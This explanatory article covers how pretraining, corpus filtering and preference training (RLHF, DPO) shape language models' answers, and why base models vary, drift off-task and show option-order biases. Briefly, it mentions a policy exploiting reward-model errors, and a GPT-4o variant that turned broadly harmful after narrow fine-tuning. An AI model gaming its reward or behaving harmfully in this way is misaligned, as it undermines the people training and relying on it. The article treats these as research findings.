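# How human feedback narrows a language model's answers, and why base models are unstable and sometimes extreme

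## What do pretraining and human feedback each do to a language model?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and software can then draw a continuation at random according to those probabilities. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers build in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. During post-training, the developer trains the base model further to answer questions and follow instructions. This phase has traditionally relied on people to judge which of several answers is better. It produces a tuned model, which many papers call an "instruct" or "chat" model.

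*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), shows how a base model and a tuned model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both responses contain the right answer, but the base model's reads like part of a web page, while the tuned model's reads like a reply.

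### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, chunks that are generally larger than a letter and smaller than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and the usual training text at 1 to 20 trillion. At each position in that text the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Training then looks at the one token that actually came next and charges the model a loss:

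loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The cross-entropy loss for a token depends on the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and zero if it was one. Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The training procedure adds up the loss over the text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time to reduce the total.

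A model lowers this loss by matching how often each token follows a given context, regardless of whether the token is true, kind or well chosen. Suppose 70% of documents continue an opening phrase one way and 30% continue it another way. A model that predicts exactly this split has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that puts 99% on the more common continuation has almost no loss when that continuation appears, but 6.6 bits when the rarer one does, for an average of 2.0 bits. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the split, including what a minority of writers would say.

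After training, the model produces an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one at random and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Krishnamurthy points out that the user's prompt has no special status in this process and is just the first part of the document. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. All possible answers to a prompt, together with their probabilities, make up the model's output distribution. There are far too many possible answers to list, so researchers usually estimate the distribution's shape by drawing many answers to the same prompt.

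The software can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities before it draws, using a setting called the temperature, τ. In effect, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that after the words "Private cars should be" a model gives "banned" 50%, "allowed" 30% and "taxed" 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those figures unchanged. At 0.5 they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at 2 they become 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. Unlike training, changing the temperature leaves the model and its original probabilities unchanged.

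To compare distributions one needs a number for how spread out they are, and the usual choice is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. In the three-word example, the entropy is 1.49 bits at a temperature of 1 and 1.23 bits at 0.5.

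### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

When pretraining works, it makes a model good at predicting what people write, which is different from being useful to someone with a question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

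Base models also often do not answer at all. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It wrote three more story requests. When they asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none, though it did answer that prompt about half the time. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, but we should expect this behaviour from the loss, because on the web a story prompt often sits in a list of story prompts, and a question about code often sits in a quiz.

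OpenAI addressed this with a series of models called InstructGPT, and the training procedure became the standard recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. OpenAI then continued to train GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), differs from pretraining only in the text it uses, which is a small collection of helpful answers instead of the web at large.

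Next came comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers that the models had written and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the data grew quickly. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A simple assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the choices people make:

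probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model predicts that raters will choose each of two equally scored answers half the time, and that they will choose an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the predictions.

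This signal is rough. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor to save money. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the others' preferred answers 69.6% of the time. The reward model gives each answer one score, even when raters disagree about it.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and score. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more probable. No person judged anything at this point; the reward model stood in for the raters. That is risky, because a reward model has errors, and a model under strong pressure to score well may find answers that exploit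 them. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty:

training score = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is the one this stage starts from, here the SFT model, and the penalty grows as the current model departs from it. The logarithm, averaged over the current model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. A larger weight β keeps the model closer to the reference model, and a smaller one lets it change more to increase its reward. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. If an answer becomes twenty times more probable than it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 20, or about 0.06 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer an answer with a 0.06-point lead 51.5% of the time.

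Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty, besides guarding against the reward model's errors, is also meant to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. So researchers already saw narrowing as a danger in the method itself. Narrowing here means that the output distribution concentrates on fewer distinct answers, which many papers call mode collapse or diversity collapse.

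The method worked very well by its own standard, which was the contractors' preferences. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had aligned the model to a particular group of people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written and judged answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers.

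### How the recipe has changed

Developers varied the procedure from the start. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold live conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. In one task the workers chose the more helpful reply, and in another they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to give such replies low scores. The team skipped SFT on demonstrations and went more or less directly to the reward model and reinforcement learning, updating both about once a week with new comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and training a language model to score well on it.

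Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The reference model and β have the same roles as in RLHF. "Preference training" covers both RLHF and DPO.

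By 2026, people supply a smaller share of the feedback. Lambert, in the edition of November 2026, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses "verifiable rewards". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this newer kind as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule. A program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a reply obeys a formatting instruction, and gives either the full reward or none. This suits arithmetic and computer code. No such program exists for judging whether a poem is good or a political answer is fair, so developers still depend on somebody's preferences there.

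Increasingly, other models write the example answers and judge which answers are better. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest view of a current pipeline because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. Its post-training runs from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports how much data the smaller, 7-billion-parameter models were trained on. In its SFT stage, the version that reasons at length before answering learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other AI models. The version for ordinary chat went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers, some of which a GPT model judged. The final reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty.

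Base models have changed as well. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, to prepare the model for the training that followed. It still predicts text, but it has already seen a fair amount of assistant-style text, so it is a less pure example of a base model than one trained only on web pages.

### A question about cars

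An imagined base model is given the question "Should private cars be banned from city centres?" We can sort everything it might write into four kinds of text, with these probabilities.

| Kind of text | Probability | Contribution to entropy (−p log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong yes | 15% | 0.41 bits |
| Strong no | 15% | 0.41 bits |
| Balanced answer | 40% | 0.53 bits |
| Off-task text | 30% | 0.52 bits |
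| Total | 100% | 1.87 bits |

These numbers are invented. The off-task share covers the sort of thing GPT-3 did with the frog and the code, and might include a list of further debate topics or a quiz item with four options and no answer. An entropy of 1.87 bits is close to the maximum of 2 for four categories, so this model is close to picking a kind of text at random. The figure measures variety only across the four kinds. Each kind contains a vast number of different wordings, so the entropy over exact texts would be much higher. A model could therefore lose much of the variety in its phrasing without any change in the table, or stop arguing one side while its phrasing stayed just as varied.

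Parts of the usual account of what human feedback does to a language model need correcting. According to that account, the model's answers are at first wide-ranging, erratic and sometimes extreme because it imitates everybody who writes on the web, and feedback makes them neutral and steady because raters reward such answers.

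## What is in web text, and why does a model trained on it learn many voices?

Developers throw away most of the web's text before training, so a base model does not imitate everyone who writes there. The text usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from web data. Dolma 3, the corpus for OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, is more mixed and contains 5.93 trillion tokens, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Common Crawl web pages make up 76.1% of those tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Wikipedia and its textbook project, Wikibooks, together make up 0.04%.

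These collections have used Reddit, a large discussion site, both to select web pages and as a source of text. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI relied on Reddit users to filter for quality, taking only pages they had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users. *OLMo* (2024) lists 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts in the first Dolma corpus, beside 2,180 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Dolma 3 does not list Reddit as a separate pretraining source, but a later stage of training uses some Reddit posts that another model has rewritten.

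### Kinds of page

The label "Common Crawl" identifies how a page reached the corpus, but not who wrote it or why. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified web pages into 24 formats and 24 topics. They had a large Llama model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. They ran these classifiers over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, from which simple rules had already removed junk and duplicates. On pages where the large model was confident, the format classifier matched its label 91.8% of the time, so the shares below are approximate.

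The same study measured how two widely used quality filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu scores each page for educational value, using a small model trained on another model's ratings. DCLM-fasttext scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
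| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials and other long non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Reference articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Forums and comment threads, which people tend to have in mind when they call web text extreme, make up less than a tenth of the unfiltered sample, a smaller share than product pages. Blogs, comments, reviews and question-and-answer forums together make up about a third, which is roughly the share written by private individuals under their own name or a username. Much of this writing is about cooking, sport or films. Politics is the topic of 7.9% of the sample.

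FineWeb-Edu halves the share of comments and forums, to 4.4% of the text, and quadruples the share of reference articles. DCLM-fasttext raises the share of comments and forums by half, to 12.4%, probably because chat with an assistant resembles chat between people. Two developers who both filter for "quality" could therefore train base models on very different amounts of argument. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3 by topic only, so there are no comparable figures for format for Olmo 3.

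### What the filters remove

For Dolma 3, the Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. The first filters removed spam and adult sites on a blocklist, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion. The team then selected documents by quality and rebalanced the topics, strongly favouring science, mathematics and software. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, or one in eighty of the original documents.

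The quality step matters most for which voices remain in the training data. To train their classifier, Ettinger and colleagues used ordinary web pages as examples of low quality. Their high-quality examples were chatbot conversations, other instruction data, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In one example they give, the selection discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeats the highest-scoring 5% seven times. Training can therefore repeat a page that reads like a good assistant's answer and leave out an incoherent rant on the same subject.

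The web-page steps they list include no separate classifier for insults or extreme opinions, but other developers do filter for such content. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), points to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which describes filtering the pretraining text to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". A quality filter alone removes extreme pages only when they are also badly written or unlike the classifier's examples of good text.

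### Why leaving out a voice raises the loss

Even after all this, the corpus contains a great many kinds of writer, and the training loss gives the model a reason to keep them all. The 70/30 example above was one case of a general identity. If p stands for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities, then

average loss = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The first term is the entropy of the text, which training cannot reduce. The second is the KL divergence, with the average taken over what people wrote. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

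Suppose 5% of the writers who discuss a question hold some unpopular view. A model that assigns the view a probability of 5% has an average loss of 0.29 bits on the choice of view, while a model that assigns it 0.1% has an average loss of 0.50 bits. The loss would be infinite if the model assigned it a probability of zero.

The opposite mistake, giving probability to text that nobody writes, adds little to a model's loss. A model that wastes 10% of its probability this way but divides the rest correctly loses only 0.15 bits. No real model can match the frequencies exactly, so it does better to include too much than too little. This helps to explain why a base model's output distribution has a long tail of odd and off-task text as well as a range of views.

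However, the loss weights people by how much of their text is in the training data, so a prolific commenter has more influence than someone who posts once, and a page that the developer repeats seven times has seven times the weight. A writer's position may also depend on only a few tokens in a long comment, while the loss is summed over all of them, so the model mostly learns to predict a forum thread's wording. We should therefore expect a model to learn only rough proportions of opinion on a minor question.

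Wettig and colleagues measured how filtering training data affects a model's ability to predict unfiltered text. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each, with and without quality filtering, and tested them on held-out unfiltered text. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, was 12.1 for the model trained on the unfiltered mix, 14.0 after filtering with DCLM-fasttext and 14.7 after filtering with FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model's loss was 0.28 bits per token higher than the unfiltered model's. Yet both filtered models scored higher on question-answering benchmarks, so even during pretraining, a change that makes a model more useful can make it worse at predicting the full range of text.

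The team also tested a sample that matched FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category. Perplexity rose only to 12.9, so most of the lost coverage must come from the filter picking atypical pages within each category, such as forum threads that are unlike most forum threads.

Human feedback also makes models worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and an early OLMo with RLHF models built on them, measuring perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news stories that appeared after the models were built. The tuned models did worse on all nine, even on transcripts of helpful assistants, which are close to what the tuning was for. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the tuned ones still did worse.

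The tuned models were more confident than the base models only on their own kind of writing. When they continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, against well below 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. Li and colleagues also trained simple predictors on the models' internal activity. Predictors built on the base model anticipated the tuned model's text better than predictors built on the tuned model anticipated the base model's text. This fits the idea that the tuned model's answers lie within the base model's range, though part of the difference may only mean that the tuned model's text is easier to predict in general. The tuned models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused these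 differences.

### An answer as a mixture of sources

A model that has learned to predict many kinds of document has to work out, for each new prompt, which kind it is looking at. A simple formula describes the result:

P(answer given prompt) = Σ P(source given prompt) × P(answer given source)

The sum runs over kinds of source. The first factor is how likely it is that this prompt comes from such a source, and the second is how often the source gives that answer. (Strictly, the second factor also depends on the question in the prompt.)

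Suppose the earlier question about banning cars could come from a news article, a forum or a questionnaire. In this example, which uses invented numbers, news articles account for half of the probability but rarely state a strong opinion, while forum posts often do. Without further clues about the source, strong opinions make up 22.5% of answers.

Now we add forum cues to the prompt, such as a username and the words "unpopular opinion, but". Suppose these cues are eight times as likely in a forum post as in a news article, and half as likely in a questionnaire as in a news article. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each source's share by the relative likelihood of the cues in that source, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for news, 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for the forum and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the questionnaire. Dividing each by their total of 3 gives the new shares.

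| Source | Share without cues | Strong opinions within source | Contribution | Share with forum cues | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Forum | 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Questionnaire | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| All sources | 100% | | 22.5% | 100% | 49% |

The share of strong opinions has more than doubled, although the model and the views in each source are unchanged. Different cues would have the opposite effect. If the prompt offers lettered options, with likelihoods of 1 : 0.5 : 20, the questionnaire gets 86% of the probability and strong opinions fall to 11%. A researcher who measures a base model's opinions with multiple-choice questions supplies these same cues, so the answers will mostly reflect the questionnaire source.

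Filtering the corpus also changes each source's share. If a developer halves the forum text, as FineWeb-Edu roughly does, and the other two sources grow in proportion, strong opinions drop from 22.5% to 14.5% when the prompt has no cues. The forum answers are as heated as before, and a prompt with enough forum cues will still produce them.

The model keeps updating its estimate of the text's source as it writes. If the first sentence reads like an angry comment, a forum becomes a more probable source, which makes an angry second sentence more probable too. This is one reason a base model's style can vary a good deal between answers but stay consistent within each one.

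### Base models as simulators

The formula describes a model's outputs, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to a source, since we can write any distribution as a mixture of others. According to a more ambitious account, a base model learns to simulate the people behind the text. The pseudonymous writer Janus and Jacob Andreas each proposed a version of this in 2022, as did Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, restates the idea and collects the evidence for it.

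Marks and colleagues argue that to predict how a forum dispute will continue, it helps to keep track of what each participant wants, believes and sounds like. In their example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, continued a story in which a woman called Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing a plausible ending requires some representation of what David knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call such characters personas and distinguish them from the model that produces them. On this account, it makes little sense to ask what a base model thinks about cars in cities, because the same model will write the cyclist's complaint and the motorist's reply in one thread, and each of those characters has an opinion.

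Looking inside the networks gives the best evidence that pretraining creates reusable representations of types of people, and that later training draws on them. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues on a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad examples. One internal pattern of activity largely controlled the harmful behaviour, and researchers could adjust the pattern to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. The same pattern was active on pretraining documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found an internal direction that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour in tuned models. The direction was already present in the base versions, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

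Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence may be skewed, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. The theory is also fairly hard to disprove. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then took that back. Few people write like this, and Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model portraying its character badly. They may be right, but if every inhuman answer counts as a poor portrayal, few observations could count against the theory. They also say they are unsure how complete it is.

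There are two further reasons to take "many authors" loosely. First, predicting a text is a different task from writing it. A scientist copies a measurement from a notebook, while the model has to predict it from the preceding paragraphs, so the model need not produce the sentence the way its author did. Second, much of the web hardly has an author in the relevant sense. Product pages and lists of links make up 19.4% of Wettig and colleagues' unfiltered sample. "Many kinds of document, some of which contain people" is clumsier, but it fits the corpus better and also covers the base model's tendency to answer a question with a quiz.

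Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, extends the picture to tuned models by treating a base model as a distribution over worlds that could have produced its training text. Further training on polite, neutral answers then acts as evidence for worlds in which people write that way far more often than they do in ours. In the formula, this training changes the probabilities of the sources for every prompt at once. Jozdien's example is an early tuned version of GPT-3 that hedged when asked whether bugs are real. Jozdien is only moderately confident in the idea and bases it on a handful of such outputs, but it explains why a small amount of new text could alter answers on subjects the text never mentions.

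### Assistant text in recent base models

One of those sources for Olmo 3, a recent base model, is other chatbots. After its main pretraining run, the model went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to improve particular skills. About 58% of these tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, which mostly means that a language model wrote or rewrote them. They include math problems with solutions, reasoning traces from several companies' models, and 6.1 billion tokens of instructions with answers. The largest question-and-answer source, at 5.9 billion tokens, consists of posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. This rewriting keeps the facts in those threads but removes most of the original writers' voices.

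Synthetic text of this kind makes up only about 1% of all the tokens in Olmo 3's base training, and it comes near the end. In a trial on an intermediate version of the mix, adding the instructions and reasoning traces raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7, which gave the developers a clear reason to include them. The trials also showed that a base model readily picks up a format. When the instruction data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began printing them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.4 to 0 because the grading software could no longer read the answers. The team replaced the markers with blank lines.

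Refusals are the most striking sign of the assistant in base models. Kissane and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The rates are rough because small changes to a prompt can shift a base model's behaviour considerably, but they contradict the common assumption that refusal begins with post-training.

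Chatbot text in the corpus is an obvious explanation for two of the three models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web. Commenters added that Qwen's developers deliberately included instruction data and text by earlier Qwen models in the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next version. The third model, LLaMA 1, is harder to explain this way because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, without the moral explanations that its chat version gave.

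The mixture view may explain this. The prompts labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. One commenter remarked that assistants in human writing quite often refuse harmful instructions, and another thought that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". A test in the same discussion supports this view. Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public corpus, refused 13% of the requests when the prompt contained only the two labels. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, often with replies that it did not understand or could not help.

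## Why does a base model answer the same question differently each time?

People use the word "unstable" for four different behaviors in base models. They often mean that a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, for example, went from refusing 13% of harmful requests to refusing all of them when the prompt included a short description of the assistant as helpful and polite. A base model can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt, or support something in answer to one question and oppose it in answer to a closely related one. Finally, it can stray from the task, as GPT-3 did when it answered a request for a story with more requests for stories. Each behavior has its own cause, and a model can show one without the others.

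### Sending the same prompt twice

A base model's answers vary because the software picks at random from a wide range of possible texts, even though the model and its probabilities stay the same. In the invented example about banning cars from city centres, the chance that two draws produce the same kind of text is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.295, so two answers differ in kind about 70% of the time.

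A question about cars leaves open what kind of person is answering, and each random draw can settle that differently, so the varying answers are not garbled versions of one view the model holds. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game picks an object at the start, but a chatbot in the same role never fixes on one. Each of its answers rules some objects out, and several usually remain. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that fits all the earlier answers just as well.

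Tuned models vary much less. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 20 opinion-survey questions and five descriptions of respondents for each. A tuned model answered each of the 100 combinations 50 times. For 57 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times, and for 80, its most common answer made up more than 90% of its answers.

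Some current models are steadier still, partly because of the settings used to test them. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three tuned models each received every respondent's profile ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two survey questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. The temperature was only 0.2, which turns a 60/40 split between two answers into 88/12, so a model can answer much more consistently in such a test than its probabilities before the temperature adjustment would suggest.

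Lowering the temperature all the way to zero removes the variation between repeated draws. It does nothing about the other three kinds of instability.

### Continuing the prompt instead of answering it

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) always selected each model's most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect their results. They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with a version trained on 1,030 instructions with answers, and another language model judged which had responded better. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where two equally good models would each win half. An early OLMo base model won 4.7%.

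The usual explanation is that a base model continues an instruction as text instead of answering it. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a likely next line is a request for a cake recipe. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the base model also had not learned which answers suit which instructions. They compared the probability it gave to an instruction's real answer with the probability it gave to a good answer to a different instruction. The base Llama model gave the real answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. So pretraining had already connected instructions with suitable answers, and the problem was that other kinds of text were more probable than any answer.

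Very small changes were enough to make the base model give some of those answers. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model's probabilities. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the text, penalised repeated tokens, and shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. None of the rules used the instruction, yet the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. The rule about ending the text addresses the problem seen earlier in the Llama model, which correctly named George W. Bush and then kept writing.

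Longer answers give a base model more chances to leave the task. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance at each token that the text turns into something else, such as the next item in a quiz. A 20-token answer then stays on the task 90% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 37% of the time. Once a quiz item appears, it is part of the document the model is continuing, so further quiz items become more likely.

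Most surveys of base models avoid this problem by never having the model write an answer. The researcher labels the options with letters and measures only how probable each letter is as the next token. This keeps the model on the task but introduces biases of its own.

### Option letters and option order

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this method to 43 models, base and tuned, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The researchers used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey covering topics such as sex, health insurance and income. Each prompt gave the question and the lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers then rescaled the probabilities of the letters to sum to one.

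In the census, men and women are almost equally common, while most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet the base models' answers to both questions had about the same entropy. Entropy depended on the size of the model, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly whatever the question.

This suggested that the models were responding to the layout, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders. The invented figures below show how reordering separates a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer.

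| Options as shown | Probability of the letter A | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 80% | 80% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 75% | 55% |

Averaged over both orders, the model leans 5 points towards yes and 25 points towards whichever answer is labelled A. With only the first order, it would appear to lean heavily towards yes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the lean towards A "A-bias". They found substantial A-bias in every model they tested, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

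When the base models' answers were averaged over the different orders of the options, the options came out nearly equally likely, with entropy close to its maximum for models of every size and on every question. Almost all the differences between base models' answers had come from the option letters and their order. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question after the same averaging, but this did not reliably bring them closer to the American population's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

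The even average shows that the content of the options had little influence, but the model could still have strongly favored one answer on each prompt. A model that always picked A would also average exactly 50/50, because each answer is labeled A half the time. The larger base models, however, were close to evenly split on single prompts even before the correction.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favor the option labeled A because "A" so often begins an English sentence. "I" begins even more of them, so the researchers replaced the label B with I. Small models then favored I instead of A. When the researchers used letters that are closer to one another in frequency, such as R, S and N, the bias towards particular labels fell somewhat, but the models' answers depended more on the position of an option in the list. When the content of a question gives a base model little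 to go on, its answer seems to depend on whatever other regularities are in the prompt.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses another method to separate the effects of letters and positions, on questions with a correct answer. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the chosen option noticeably reduced the bias of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model. Keeping the letters but shuffling them changed the bias little. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests, possibly because the models' preferences for certain letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out.

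An option's position also matters for tuned models that write out their choice. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, running each version of each question 25 times. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold. When the researchers reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept exactly the same spread of answers on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, and the smallest Llama model on none.

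The letter method has another weakness with tuned models, because the most probable letter sometimes differs from the answer the model then writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a mismatch rate of 56.8% for one tuned model, Gemma 7B. The written answers were also less biased than the letters in every model tested except Mistral 7B. So some of the bias that researchers report in tuned models comes from the measurement method.

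Rewording a question can change a base model's answer because it changes the mixture of sources the model draws on. One phrasing of a question about cars may resemble an exam paper and another a campaign leaflet, and people respond to exams and leaflets differently. Context also affects how people answer surveys. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans rated Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when they had just answered the same question about Al Gore.

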